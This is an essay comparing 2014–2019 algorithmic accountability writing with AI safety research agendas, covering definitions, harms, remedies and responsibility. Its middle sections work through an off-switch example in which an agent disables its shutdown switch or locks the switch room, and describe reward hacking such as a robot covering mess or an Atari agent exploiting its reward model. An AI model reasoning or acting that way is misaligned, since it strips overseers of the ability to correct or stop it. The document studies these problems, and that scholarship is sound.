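# Automated decision systems and intelligent agents: what accountability and safety agendas studied, 2014–2019

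## Two ways of naming the problem, 2014–2019

Between 2014 and 2019, two groups wrote about the harm that computing can do. Lawyers, social scientists, journalists and researchers on fairness in machine learning produced accountability documents, which were papers, reports and laws about the data and software that institutions use to decide who gets a loan, a benefit or bail. Machine-learning researchers and people who study the long-term risks of AI produced safety documents, which were research agendas about machines that pursue goals and how they might go wrong.

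On the accountability side, in 2014 the law professors Danielle Citron and Frank Pasquale published *The Scored Society*, on due process for automated predictions, and Nicholas Diakopoulos wrote *Algorithmic Accountability* for the Tow Center for Digital Journalism, on how to investigate software whose workings outsiders cannot see. In 2016 Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst published *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, and in April the European Union adopted its General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Members of the FAT/ML community (fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning) wrote *Principles for Accountable Algorithms and a Social Impact Statement for Algorithms* for developers and product managers (Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues, 2016). AI Now, later an institute at New York University, issued its first report in 2016. Its second was the *AI Now 2017 Report* (Campolo,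 Sanfilippo and colleagues, 2017).

The safety literature is smaller. It includes the philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) and the computer scientist Stuart Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019). *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (Russell, Dewey and Tegmark, 2016), first printed in *AI Magazine* in 2015, set out the research programme behind an open letter that gathered over 8,000 signatures. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (Amodei, Olah and colleagues, 2016) narrowed the subject to accidents, meaning unintended and harmful behaviour that emerges from poor design of an AI system.

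Bo, Aoyagui and colleagues (2026), in *Studying People to Study AI*, describe "AI ethics" and "AI safety" as the two dominant camps in their field and say both formally began in the mid-2010s. On their account, ethics grew out of older studies of how algorithms affect society and gained momentum after working systems had caused visible, documented harm. Safety began with alignment, the problem of making a system pursue what its designers or users intend. The division was less clear at the time than it looks from 2026. Google, for example, employed people on both sides. Amodei, Olah and their co-author Dan Mané worked at Google Brain, and Meredith Whittaker, who co-wrote AI Now's 2017 report, worked at Google Open Research.

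### The terms

An *algorithm* is a step-by-step set of operations for carrying out a task. This definition is close to the one in the *Statement on Algorithmic Transparency and Accountability* (2017), by the US Public Policy Council of the Association for Computing Machinery (ACM), a professional society. Richardson (2022), in *Defining and Demystifying Automated Decision Systems*, uses the algorithm for solving a Rubik's Cube to show how broad the term is, since most technologies contain algorithms and few of them raise policy questions.

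An *automated decision system* is software that makes, or helps an institution make, decisions about people, such as a program a school district uses to rate its teachers. Discussions of these systems usually involve two legal ideas. *Disparate impact* is the effect of a practice that is neutral on its face but burdens a legally protected group more than others. For example, a minimum height for police recruits does not mention sex but excludes more women than men. *Due process* is the right to notice, reasons and a chance to contest a decision. Stating the offence on a parking ticket and explaining how to appeal is a small part of due process.

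Russell and colleagues define an *intelligent agent* as a system that perceives and acts in some environment. A robot vacuum cleaner, for example, senses walls and carpet and steers accordingly. An agent's *objective* is the quantity its makers build or train it to maximise, such as the amount of dirt the vacuum collects. *Reinforcement learning* means training a system by rewarding the results of its actions, much as an owner teaches a dog to sit by giving it biscuits. The *reward function* is the rule that sets how much reward each result receives, and it is the objective in reinforcement learning.

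### A role and a way of working

The term "automated decision system" refers to a role in an institution, which very simple software can fill. Richardson, writing after the period, offers legislators two definitions. The broad one, for inquiries and inventories, covers software, models and even any "formula" that uses computation to aid or replace a government decision. The narrow one, for bans and audit duties, also requires the decision to affect people's opportunities, access, liberties, rights or safety. A spreadsheet that ranks applicants for public housing meets both definitions. One of her test cases for the narrow definition is the gang database, in which police record people they believe are gang members.

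Whether a program counts as an automated decision system depends on how it is used, so it can enter or leave the category without any change to its code. *Algorithmic Impact Assessments* (Reisman, Schultz and colleagues, 2018), a proposal for how public agencies should review such systems, gives the example of an official who types up notes from an important meeting and runs the spell-checker. That use should not require an assessment. But if the same official used the spell-checker to count mistakes in job applications and rejected the ten with the most, it would be part of a hiring system, and an unfair one for applicants writing in a second language.

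Someone therefore has to decide which roles count, and Reisman and colleagues left that to each agency. An education department might cover "systems, tools, or statistical models used to measure or evaluate" a teacher's performance, and a criminal justice agency could use the same wording for a defendant's risk of reoffending. They also wanted "system" to cover more than software, because judges and police officers influence the inputs to a risk score and interpret the result. Borrowing the GDPR's definition of profiling could miss some predictive policing tools, because it covers the automated evaluation of a person and these tools rate places. Rating places can still have a disparate impact on the people who live there.

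The term "agent" describes how a system works. Russell and colleagues list the modules of a typical agent design as predictive models, state estimates, utility functions (numerical scores for outcomes), policies (rules for choosing actions) and learning elements. The list includes neither the system's owner nor the people it affects. The vacuum cleaner is the same agent in a flat, a hotel or a police station. It would stop being an agent only if an engineer changed the machine itself, for example by removing its sensors and leaving it to roll in a straight line.

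The two categories partly overlap. The housing spreadsheet is a decision system but hardly an agent, while the vacuum cleaner is an agent that decides nothing about anyone's rights. A program that read payroll data every week, reset each claimant's benefit and learned from the results would be both. Such cases are the most useful for comparing the two literatures, because differences in how they describe the same machine cannot be due to differences between machines.

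The word "agent" is also vague. Its definition sets no minimum for what counts as perceiving or acting, so it could be stretched to include a scoring program that "perceives" a file and "acts" by printing a number. The spreadsheet is excluded only if acting means more than producing an output for someone else to use. Whether software counts as an agent when it advises a human who signs off on the decision depends on that reading.

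### Three questions

Three questions apply to any case, whether it is described as an automated decision system or as an intelligent agent: which harms the description makes visible, which remedies follow from it, and who is held responsible.

A harm counts as visible if a paper names it or if the paper's definition supplies the words needed to state it. The second condition is needed because a harm may be left out for reasons of space or taste, so an omission alone proves little about the paper's chosen object of study. The main candidates for responsibility are the developer, which builds a system, and the deployer, which uses it on others. With teacher ratings, the developer may be a software company and the deployer is the school district.

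Boston's school assignment system is a convenient test case. Richardson recounts that in 2014, Boston Public Schools tried to address decades of segregation with a system that assigned pupils by geography and aimed to give families better choices near home. A 2018 evaluation found that the system had missed most of its goals and had intensified segregation across the city's schools.

If we first treat it as an automated decision system, the harm is segregation, which affects some groups of children more than others. The remedies proposed by Reisman and colleagues would have the district publish a description and an assessment of the system before adopting it, invite comments, let the public take a deficient assessment to an oversight body or a court, and repeat the process regularly, perhaps every two years. The school district is responsible throughout, whoever wrote the software.

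Boston's assignment rule can also be treated as a system with an objective. Amodei and colleagues describe an accident, very broadly, as a situation in which a designer had some task in mind and the system built for it produced harmful and unexpected results. Boston fits that description closely, even though no robot is involved. The harm is still segregation, but the remedy changes. A designer would look at what the assignment rule optimises and might add a term for the mix of pupils at each school. Responsibility also falls on the designer, and for the repair it makes no difference whether the designer works for the district or for a contractor.

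In this one case, the two descriptions agree about the harm but differ over the remedy, who is responsible, and how people learn of the failure. Boston learned of it because the school system commissioned an evaluation, which Richardson says most government projects of this kind lack. A duty to evaluate in public follows easily from the idea of an institution deciding about people, but not from the idea of an agent pursuing an objective. A safety researcher could fairly reply that testing is part of good design, but a designer can test thoroughly without making the results public.

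### Thirteen documents and their nouns

Each group's choice of what to study may have shaped what it saw, so this section starts with the nouns each document uses for its subject, which are listed in the table. Nouns from titles are weaker evidence than nouns from the text, because titles are also written to attract readers.

| Date | Document | Side | Noun for its object | Where |
|---|---|---|---|---|
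| 2014 | Bostrom, *Superintelligence* | Safety | "superintelligence" | Title |
| 2014 | Citron and Pasquale, *The Scored Society* | Accountability | "automated predictions" | Title |
| 2014 | Diakopoulos, *Algorithmic Accountability* | Accountability | "black boxes" | Title |
| 2015 | Russell and colleagues | Safety | "intelligent agents", "AI systems" | Text |
| 2016 | Barocas and Selbst, *Big Data's Disparate Impact* | Accountability | "big data" | Title |
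| April 2016 | GDPR | Accountability | "automated processing", "profiling" | Text |
| 2016 | Amodei and colleagues | Safety | "machine learning systems", "AI systems", "RL agents" | Text |
| 2016 | Diakopoulos, Friedler and colleagues | Accountability | "automated decision making algorithms", "algorithmic systems" | Text |
| 2016 | AI Now's first report | Accountability | "artificial intelligence technologies" | Title |
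| January 2017 | ACM US Public Policy Council | Accountability | "algorithms", "analytic systems" | Text |
| October 2017 | Campolo and colleagues | Accountability | "AI and algorithmic systems" | Text |
| April 2018 | Reisman and colleagues | Accountability | "automated decision system" | Text |
| 2019 | Russell, *Human Compatible* | Safety | "artificial intelligence" | Title |

"Agents" appears only in safety rows, and "algorithms" and "decision" only in accountability rows. "AI" appears in both, with different meanings. In AI Now's 2017 report, Campolo and colleagues apply it to everything from early rule-based systems to deep neural networks, which would include a benefits calculator that follows fixed rules and learns nothing. Amodei and colleagues use it for machines that learn. For concreteness, they discuss reinforcement-learning agents and supervised systems, which learn from labelled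 examples. AI Now and Russell and colleagues both cite the same textbook, by Russell and Peter Norvig. Sorting these documents by whether they use "AI" would put AI Now with the safety researchers, although the first recommendation of its 2017 report concerns public agencies and due process.

In the table, the exact phrase "automated decision system" first appears in 2018, the year New York City put it into a law. Earlier accountability authors wrote about predictions, data and algorithms, in no consistent order. Citron and Pasquale already had accountability concerns in 2014, so the phrase did not produce them.

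The thirteen documents share several contributors, so some of the pattern in their nouns reflects the habits of perhaps a dozen people rather than thirteen independent choices. Barocas co-wrote *Big Data's Disparate Impact*, helped draft the FAT/ML principles and edited AI Now's 2017 report with Selbst. Whittaker and Kate Crawford wrote for AI Now in 2017 and 2018. Diakopoulos contributed to two of the accountability documents, and Russell contributed to two of the four safety entries.

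By 2019 the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), an intergovernmental body, had combined the two vocabularies. In a recommendation that Richardson quotes, it defined an AI system as a machine-based system that can, for objectives set by humans, "make predictions, recommendations, or decisions influencing real or virtual environments". The definition uses the safety researchers' terms "objectives" and "environments" alongside "predictions" and "decisions", which are common in accountability work. It does not mention the institution that uses the system or the person the system decides about.

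## The intelligent agent in two research agendas, 2014–2015

Two research agendas from the winter of 2014–15 studied the intelligent agent. Soares and Fallenstein (2014), in *Aligning Superintelligence with Human Interests*, set out a programme for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group in Berkeley, California, that works on the risks of machines smarter than people. The priorities document by Russell and colleagues followed with an open letter, which Galef (2015) announced on 11 January in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*. The agendas overlap, since Russell and colleagues cite several of MIRI's papers, and Soares and Fallenstein both signed the letter. But Soares and Fallenstein wrote almost entirely about mathematics and the theory of reasoning, while Russell and colleagues began with jobs, liability and weapons.

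### MIRI's agenda

Soares and Fallenstein expected AI progress to eventually produce agents more capable than people in practically every field. They argued that almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so most such agents would have reasons to take resources that people are using and to deceive or resist anyone who tried to change them. They called a smarter-than-human system "aligned" if it reliably pursues beneficial goals. Their agenda has three parts: highly reliable agent designs, error-tolerant agent designs and value specification.

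*Highly reliable agent designs* are designs for agents that behave as intended even in situations that no programmer foresaw. Soares and Fallenstein give the example of a search program that had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. Its circuit used the tracks on the board as a makeshift radio and amplified signals from nearby computers. The program would never have found this design in a simulation containing only the parts that seemed relevant. Soares and Fallenstein conclude that tests are not enough for a very capable system, and that its builders also need a formal account of the problem it is meant to solve.

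They compare this with chess. No program searches every possible line of play, but it would be hard to trust a shortcut without first knowing what a complete search would be. In 1836, Edgar Allan Poe argued that no mere mechanism could play chess, because no move follows with necessity from the position on the board. He lacked the idea of a tree of possible moves, which Claude Shannon supplied in 1950. Soares and Fallenstein thought that the theory of intelligent agents was still missing ideas of this kind, and they picked four areas to work on:

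- *Realistic world-models.* The standard theory separates an agent from its environment, but a real machine is part of the world it reasons about.
- *Decision theory.* To compare actions, an agent has to work out what would happen if it did things that it will not in fact do. In the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players gains by betraying the other, but both lose if both betray. Under standard causal reasoning a program should betray even an exact copy of itself, although the copy will do whatever the program does.
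- *Logical uncertainty.* An agent can know exactly how a complicated machine works and still not know what it will do, because working that out takes too long.
- *Vingean reflection*, after the novelist Vernor Vinge. An agent that builds a smarter successor cannot check everything the successor will do, or the successor would not be smarter.

*Error-tolerant agent designs* let people correct the agent. Programmers today can switch a faulty system off and edit its code. Soares and Fallenstein wanted agents that would allow this even if the agents could prevent it, and called such agents corrigible. They also considered agents with an incentive to have little effect on the world, but found "little effect" hard to define. For example, an agent cannot avoid affecting the physical world, because its own memory chips are physical.

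*Value specification* concerns the choice of goal. A system whose goal was to cure cancer might kidnap test subjects, because the goal did not include everything its operators took for granted. The system could work out what they had meant and still not act on it, just as people know that natural selection "intended" sex for reproduction but use contraceptives anyway. The agenda therefore called for agents that learn values from examples. But an agent that learned from many scenes of happy people might conclude that people value human-shaped things that look happy, and build mechanical dolls. Such a system should notice when its examples are ambiguous and ask its operators what they meant.

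A commenter on *MIRI's technical research agenda*, a LessWrong forum post, doubted that anyone could develop a useful theory of safety before the capability existed. In the commenter's experience, even a primitive prototype helped greatly in thinking about safety. Soares and Fallenstein conceded in the agenda that explaining why a practical system solves the problem must wait until such systems exist, but they thought that work on stating the problem could start at once and was worth the risk of wasted effort.

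### An agent with an off-switch

Much of the agenda starts from a picture of an agent that picks the action with the highest expected utility. For each action *a*, the agent lists the possible outcomes *o*, multiplies the utility of each outcome by its probability given that action, and adds up the results:

EU(*a*) = Σ P(*o* | *a*) × U(*o*)

According to *Artificial Intelligence and the Problem of Control*, Daniel Bernoulli introduced utility in 1738 as an internal measure of value, in place of external measures such as money, and John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern gave utility theory its axioms in 1944. AI researchers adopted a closely related idea, that a machine is intelligent to the extent that we can expect its actions to achieve its objectives.

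Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 for finishing a task. There is a 0.3 chance that someone will switch the agent off before it finishes, which gives it a utility of 0. The agent can disable the switch, which reduces its utility by 1.

- Leaving the switch alone yields 0.7 × 10 + 0.3 × 0 = 7.
- Disabling the switch yields 10 − 1 = 9.

The agent therefore disables the switch. Its utility function contains no term for survival, and the switch matters only because an agent that is off cannot finish the task. Disabling the switch raises expected utility whenever the chance of shutdown times the value of the task is greater than the utility lost by disabling it. Any chance above 0.1 is enough here, and if the task were worth 1,000, any chance above 0.001 would be. Russell and colleagues make the same argument without numbers and conclude that such a system would rationally avoid deactivation.

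This result depends on several assumptions. The agent's model of the world must include the switch, and the agent must consider disabling it as a possible action. Its utility function must count the finished task but not whether anyone wanted the agent to stop. The example also assumes that disabling the switch always works and that the utility function stays fixed. A chess program does not resist when someone closes its window, because its model contains only the board. Soares and Fallenstein say that maximising expected utility is "not a full specification", since it does not define which actions are available or what would happen after each one. They spend most of the first part of their agenda trying to fill those gaps.

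Raising the penalty for disabling the switch to 4 reduces the payoff from disabling it to 6, so the agent leaves the switch alone. But Soares and Fallenstein expect penalties for manipulation and deception to fail, because an agent could resist in ways that the definitions of those terms do not cover. In this example, the agent could avoid the penalty by locking the door to the switch room instead.

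Another repair is to give shutdown a value of its own. If shutdown is worth 12, the agent does best by pressing the switch itself. If shutdown is worth 8, leaving the switch alone yields 9.4, and the agent would still prevent shutdown if it could do so without losing anything, since that yields 10. The agent has no reason to cause or prevent shutdown only when shutdown is worth exactly 10. Soares and Fallenstein call the search for such preferences the "shutdown problem". They describe Stuart Armstrong's utility indifference, a technique of this kind, as a partial solution. One weakness is that at exactly 10, the agent also gains nothing by repairing a broken switch.

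### From "Superintelligence" to "Agent Foundations"

MIRI announced a new title for its agenda, *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests*, in an update of 15 July 2016 to *Our new technical research agenda overview*. The new title was meant to distinguish the agenda from a second one, on machine-learning systems, which MIRI published twelve days later. MIRI said in *New paper* (2016) that it would divide its time about equally between the two agendas. Amodei and colleagues had also turned to present-day machine learning that year.

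The agenda had the same object of study under both titles, since the 2014 text already had "agent designs" in two of its headings. MIRI explains on its page for *Agent Foundations* that little is known about the design of future systems, so it works on basic concepts that are likely to be useful for many designs. This also helps to explain why the agenda mentions so few people, since nobody has yet bought, worked with or lived near a machine that hasn't been designed.

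### The priorities behind the open letter

Russell and colleagues say that AI research had focused for about 20 years on building intelligent agents, which they describe as "systems that perceive and act in some environment". They divide their questions into short-term and long-term.

The first short-term questions are economic. One is which jobs automation will take over and in what order. A related concern is that the resulting inequality may fall disproportionately along lines of race, class and gender. Possible responses include retraining, tax changes and a basic income. Another question is what makes a population flourish when its members do not need to work, as with aristocrats in antiquity and many citizens of Qatar today.

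"Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence" notes that if self-driving cars halved the roughly 40,000 annual US traffic deaths, car makers might get "not 20,000 thank-you notes, but 20,000 lawsuits". It asks which legal framework would best secure the safety benefits, and mentions law professor Ryan Calo's proposal for a Federal Robotics Commission. It also raises the ethical question of how a car should weigh a small probability of injuring someone against near-certain and costly damage to property, and asks whether national standards should settle such trade-offs. Finally, it asks how the right to privacy applies when AI systems can interpret surveillance footage, phone calls and emails.

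Russell and colleagues changed their wording on autonomous weapons during 2015. In the draft of 23 January, they asked how armies could fit such weapons into the chain of command so that "responsibility and liability be distributed". In the version they published in *AI Magazine* in December, responsibility and liability should instead "remain associated with specific human actors". The later wording requires an army to name someone, whereas an army could satisfy the earlier wording by spreading responsibility so thinly that nobody answered for a death.

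The technical questions fall under four headings:

- *Verification* asks whether a system satisfies its formal requirements. A typical proof shows that if the environment meets certain assumptions, the system's behaviour meets certain requirements.
- *Validity* asks whether those requirements were the right ones. A robot vacuum cleaner with the goal of cleaning up as much dirt as possible could empty its container onto the floor and clean up the same dirt again. The requirement should have been a clean floor.
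- *Security* is about keeping unauthorised people from manipulating the system.
- *Control* is about keeping meaningful human control over a system once it is running, for example when a self-driving car hands the wheel back to its driver.

The long-term section repeats these headings for much more capable systems. Verification becomes harder if a system can rewrite itself, and security has to include ways to contain systems that might cause harm. Russell and colleagues also explain why programmers could not just give an agent the law as its objective. Even a literal translation of a body of law into a utility function is far beyond current methods, and it would work badly because legislators assume that people with ordinary background values will interpret what they write.

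### Harms, remedies and responsibility

Soares and Fallenstein mainly describe harm on the scale of humanity, caused by an agent that pursues the wrong goal or resists correction. They do not mention discrimination or due process. Discrimination is easy to express in their terms, as an outcome that the utility function leaves out. Due process is harder to express because it concerns how someone reached a decision as well as the result. But they argue that a good measure of an agent should score the whole history of its environment, and a history in which a claimant never received reasons could score lower than one in which she did. Their formal framework could therefore represent a denial of due process, although nothing in the agenda would lead a researcher to look for it.

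Russell and colleagues name many more harms, including unemployment, inequality, loss of privacy and the use of weapons by oppressors. Their document shows that an agenda about agents can include legal and social questions, but the definition of an agent did little to produce those questions. The word "agent" does not appear in the published sections on the economy and on law and ethics, which discuss automation, vehicles, weapons and "AI systems". The questions may have come from Calo and the economist Erik Brynjolfsson, whom Russell and colleagues thank for feedback and whose work they cite in these sections.

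The remedies differ in the same way. Soares and Fallenstein call for theory, which they think should come before anyone builds the system. Russell and colleagues also want technical research, along with liability rules, national standards, economic policy and possibly a weapons ban. None of these remedies gives people a way to contest a particular decision that affects them.

MIRI's agenda assigns responsibility to designers, who "will take on a responsibility of unprecedented scale". The nearest thing to a deployer is the "operator", whose preferences the agent should learn. The agenda does not clearly separate operators from programmers, so it would be hard to distinguish a company that builds an agent from one that buys it. It does acknowledge that operators can be dangerous, since full control over a superintelligent system would give a few people enormous power. It barely discusses institutions.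 The 2014 text raises the concern that competing teams might have incentives to cut corners, but *Agent Foundations* omits this passage.

MIRI's agenda treats affected third parties as humanity in general, rather than as individuals with particular complaints. In 2014, Soares and Fallenstein wanted agents to act in the interest of "all humanity or perhaps all sentient life". They later shortened this to "others' common interest" and added a footnote explaining that they would not want to benefit people at the expense of sentient animals or machines.

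In the priorities document, the responsible parties include car makers, military commanders, governments and AI researchers. The third parties are workers, road users and people under surveillance. Russell and colleagues list finance and insurance as markets that AI might disrupt. The most noticeable gap is that they do not mention applicants whom insurers turn down because of a prediction, although Citron and Pasquale had written about automated scoring the year before.

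### Is a thermostat an agent?

A common objection to this vocabulary is that "agent" is too broad. A thermostat perceives and acts in an environment, because it senses the temperature of a room and turns the heating on or off. A definition that includes thermostats seems of very little use for explaining what makes a machine dangerous or worth studying.

Bent (2025) makes this objection at length in *The Term 'Agent' Has Been Diluted Beyond Utility and Requires Redefinition*. She quotes an early version of it from Michael Wooldridge and Nicholas Jennings, who warned in 1995 that "agent" might become "a noise term". In her view, large language models have made the problem worse, because companies now use the word for very different products, researchers cannot compare their tests, and policymakers may write rules around poor definitions.

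Bent proposes three minimum requirements for an agent. It must have a measurable and lasting effect on its environment. It must plan several steps towards its goals and adapt those goals to circumstances. It must also keep a representation of its environment between interactions. Systems that meet all three can be more or less agent-like in five respects, such as autonomy and learning. A basic thermostat fails because it has a fixed target and no plan. A robot vacuum cleaner passes because it stores a map and returns to its charger, although Bent says it cannot improve with experience.

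Bent also discusses the case for keeping the word broad, which she associates with the AI researcher Andrew Ng. The argument is that a strict definition might discourage new ideas and exclude useful research. She accepts that loose definitions have helped research in the past, but thinks the word is now so broad that it does more harm than good.

The 2015 definition can also be defended on the ground that Russell and colleagues did not use it to measure intelligence or danger. They judged intelligence separately, by the ability to make good decisions, plans or inferences, and by that standard a thermostat is an agent with hardly any intelligence. I find this defence convincing, but it means that their warnings depend little on the word "agent". The off-switch argument depends on a machine that can represent its switch and plan around it, which is much closer to Bent's requirements. Russell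 and colleagues also mention systems that do not fit the agent formalism easily, such as theorem-provers and powerful prediction systems, and Eric Drexler later argued that advanced AI need not take the form of agents at all.

Bent's requirements would exclude much of the software that accountability authors wrote about in 2014 and 2015. She says basic classification systems are not agents, because they only map inputs to outputs. A program that sorts loan applicants into good and bad risks would therefore not be an agent, even if a bank turned down many people because of it.

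## The cleaning robot in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", 2016

Amodei and colleagues included classifiers as well as agents in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety", so its scope covers the loan-sorting program that Bent's requirements exclude. They looked for problems that researchers could already test by experiment. Much of the public debate about accidents in 2016 concerned superintelligent machines with badly chosen objectives, and they thought such extreme scenarios encouraged imprecise speculation. Their running example is a fictional robot that cleans up messes in an office.

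### Three places where a design can fail

Amodei and colleagues sort accidents by where the design went wrong. The designer may have chosen the wrong objective, or may know the right one but find it impractical to check often. In other cases, the objective is right and the problem comes from how the system learns. If a robot that learned perfectly from unlimited data would still cause harm, the objective is at fault.

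Two of the five problems in "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" come from wrong objectives. *Negative side effects* occur when an objective covers one task and ignores everything else in the environment. A robot that earns reward only for moving a box across a room will probably knock over a vase in its way. *Reward hacking* occurs when a robot finds an easy way to earn reward that defeats the purpose of the task. If its reward depends on seeing no mess, the robot can disable its camera, cover the mess with something opaque, or hide from people who might tell it about new messes.

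Amodei and colleagues argue that wrong objectives have general causes and are therefore a topic for research, not simply the fault of careless designers. One cause is that designers reward whatever they can measure. A designer might notice that a robot usually cleans more when it uses more bleach, and reward it for using bleach. The robot would then pour bleach down the drain. Economists call this Goodhart's law: a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. Another cause is feedback. A program that prints popular ads in larger type makes them more popular still, so a brief burst of clicks can make an ad permanently dominant. Amodei and colleagues mention only a temporary loss of revenue, which falls on the advertising company, and not the effect on advertisers whose ads shrank.

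The problem of *scalable oversight* arises when the true objective takes too long to evaluate often. An ideal score for an office cleaner might be how happy the user would be after inspecting the room for a few hours. Nobody can do that for every training run, so the designer relies on signals that are easier to check, such as visible dirt. The robot also has to learn to throw away sweet wrappers but keep a stray phone, and it can ask people only occasionally whether they have lost anything. Amodei and colleagues suggest an experiment in which an agent sees its reward in a random 10% of episodes but is scored on all of them. The agent would need to learn which easily checked signals predict the true score. Sweeping dirt under a rug would make the user's reaction a worse guide to that score, so the agent would have a reason not to do it.

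The last two problems concern learning. *Safe exploration* means trying things out without causing a disaster. The robot should experiment with ways of mopping, but it should not put a wet mop in an electrical socket. Engineers can program a robot helicopter to climb whenever it gets too close to the ground. This works well when only a few things can go wrong and the engineers know all of them, but they could not list every possible failure for a system that runs a power grid. *Distributional shift* means that the world differs from the training data. A robot that learned to clean factory floors might use the same harsh chemicals in an office, or find an office pet and wash it with soap. The problem is worse when a system is confident in its mistakes. "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" reports first-hand experience of speech systems that did badly on noisy recordings while remaining highly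 confident in their transcriptions.

The classification is based entirely on the designer's work. It leaves out an office manager who bought the robot for the wrong building or ignored complaints about it, although the building could greatly affect what the robot does.

### The price of a vase

Suppose the robot gets 20 points for delivering the box and loses 1 for each step. The direct route takes 6 steps and goes through the vase, while the route around the vase takes 10.

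- Through the vase: 20 − 6 = 14.
- Around the vase: 20 − 10 = 10.

The robot breaks the vase to save four steps. If the designer subtracts a penalty *p* for breaking it, the direct route is worth 14 − *p*, and the robot goes around only if *p* is greater than 4. Neither the reward for delivery, which the robot earns on both routes, nor the price of the vase affects this choice. The threshold is the number of steps the detour adds, so a penalty of 5 would protect the vase in this room but not in a room where the detour added 12 steps.

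The original objective includes a box and some steps, and the vase counts only if a designer thinks of it and adds a term for it. Amodei and colleagues point out that an office contains many other things the robot could damage, including walls and electrical sockets, and that nobody can list them all. They therefore consider a general penalty for changing the environment.

A general penalty requires a unit for measuring change. Suppose the penalty is λ per unit, and moving the box and breaking the vase each count as one unit.

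- Through the vase: 14 − 2λ.
- Around the vase: 10 − λ.
- Staying put: 0.

The robot takes the detour if λ is between 4 and 10. Above 10, it leaves the box where it is, because moving the box also counts as a change to the environment. If the designer instead measures change by weight, and the vase weighs a tenth as much as the box, the direct route is worth 14 − 1.1λ. The detour then beats the direct route only if λ is above 40, but with λ that high the robot leaves the box where it is, so no value of λ makes it deliver the box by the detour. The designer still has to decide how much the vase matters, and does so by choosing the unit of change. Amodei and colleagues illustrate the general point with a spinning fan, which could count as constant or as constantly changing, depending on how the designer describes the room.

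"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" also points out that a robot that loses points for any difference from the starting state will resist changes that people make, for instance by putting back a chair that someone has just moved. The designer could instead compare the room with how it would have looked if the robot had stood still, but stopping suddenly can cause harm if the robot is carrying something heavy.

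Another idea is to penalise the robot's capacity to influence its surroundings, so that it does not carry a bucket of water into a room full of electronics even if it has no plan to use the water there. Empowerment, an existing measure of influence, captures how precisely an agent can control its future. By this measure, a button that cuts power to a million homes counts for at most one bit, since the agent can only press it or leave it alone. The penalty could even lead a robot to smash the vase now to remove the option of smashing it later.

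None of these formulas includes the vase's owner. Amodei and colleagues bring in her interests when they call avoiding side effects "a proxy for the thing we really care about", which is avoiding negative externalities. A negative externality is a harm to someone outside a transaction, such as factory smoke that dirties the neighbours' washing. Amodei and colleagues see no need to avoid a side effect that everyone likes. Ideally, a system would understand all the other agents around it, including people, and avoid harming their interests.

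This could mean that the robot should add up everybody's gains and losses, or that it must not harm the owner's interests. If she values her vase at 3, in the same units as the steps, a robot following the first rule will still break it, since that saves 4 and loses 3. A robot following the second rule will go around. The paper's wording favours the second rule, but the paper does not work out either one. It suggests starting with cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, in which an agent and a human work together towards the human's goals. That human is the person the robot serves, who may not own the vase. Under all of these proposals, the owner depends on how well the robot models her. None of them gives her a way to object beforehand or to claim compensation for the damage.

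### Fairness, policy and recommendations

In their introduction, Amodei and colleagues "strongly support work on privacy, security, fairness, economics, and policy", then set it aside to discuss accidents. They return to these subjects near the end, in a list of related problems. One entry covers how to make sure that machine-learning systems do not discriminate, and cites a paper on disparate impact in hiring. They describe this research as urgent and expect it to overlap with their own. They therefore knew about discrimination andchose to leave it out of the rest of the paper to limit its scope, so its absence there is poor evidence that their vocabulary prevented them from seeing it.

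Amodei and colleagues expect accidents to matter more as systems take more direct control. They write that systems that only output a recommendation to a human user, such as speech systems, "typically have relatively limited potential to cause harm". By contrast, systems with direct control, such as machines that control industrial processes, can do damage that people cannot necessarily correct or oversee.

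"Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says that systems that only make recommendations to people, such as speech systems, typically have limited potential to cause harm. This is reasonable for speech systems, because a person who reads a garbled transcript can usually see that something is wrong. But the argument depends on that person noticing the mistake and being free to ignore it, which is much less certain when a judge reads a defendant's risk score. The claim is also hard to square with an example in the paper's discussion of distributional shift, in which a classifier makes a wrong medical diagnosis with such high confidence that nobody flags the case for human inspection.

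The words "typically" and "relatively" allow for exceptions, and "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" says that safety problems can exist without autonomy. But the sentence still gives low priority to much of the software that accountability authors studied because of how that software acts, regardless of whom it affects. In this case, the focus on machines that act seems to have influenced which harms looked important.

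### One agent and one user

In *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*, Leike, Krueger and colleagues (2018) asked how to create agents that behave "in accordance with the user's intentions", which they called the agent alignment problem. This problem includes side effects and reward hacking, and they describe scalable oversight as a narrower version of it. Most of them worked at DeepMind, an AI company owned by Google's parent.

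One proposal is to have the agent learn the objective instead of writing it down. The user watches what the agent does and gives feedback, such as which of two attempts is better. A second program, the reward model, learns to predict this feedback. The agent then trains by reinforcement learning to maximise the predicted reward, while the user continues to correct the reward model. The cleaning robot's user would not have to list every vase if enough corrections taught the reward model what the user wanted to keep intact.

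The approach assumes that a machine can learn people's intentions accurately enough, and that judging a result is often easier than producing it. For tasks that are hard to judge, one trained agent can help the user evaluate the next. For instance, a user who wants an agent to write a fantasy novel could use simpler agents to summarise the plot and check the grammar. Leike and colleagues did not know whether small errors would accumulate along a chain of such agents.

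In an experiment with Atari games, researchers stopped updating the reward model and trained a new agent against it. The agent's predicted score rose while its actual game score fell sharply, because it had learned to exploit mistakes in the model. This is reward hacking in a running system, and it explains why the user has to keep giving feedback during training.

Leike and colleagues cover more technical problems than Amodei and colleagues but consider fewer people. They say they are aligning "a single agent to a single user". They leave out, "despite their obvious importance", three questions about what they call the "preference payload": whose preferences an agent should follow, how it should weigh one user's preferences against another's, and when it should disobey. They claim their method would work with any ethical or legal framework, given enough feedback.

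If the user cares about a colleague's vase, the reward model can learn to protect it, but otherwise a robot that breaks the vase is still aligned. Similarly, a debt collector's agent that did exactly what its user intended would count as aligned, however it treated the debtors. It makes practical sense to start with one user, because an agent that cannot follow one person's intentions is unlikely to balance the intentions of many. But "Concrete Problems in AI Safety" had called for a system that takes account of everyone it might harm, in its passage on externalities, and defining alignment as following the user's intentions does not require that.

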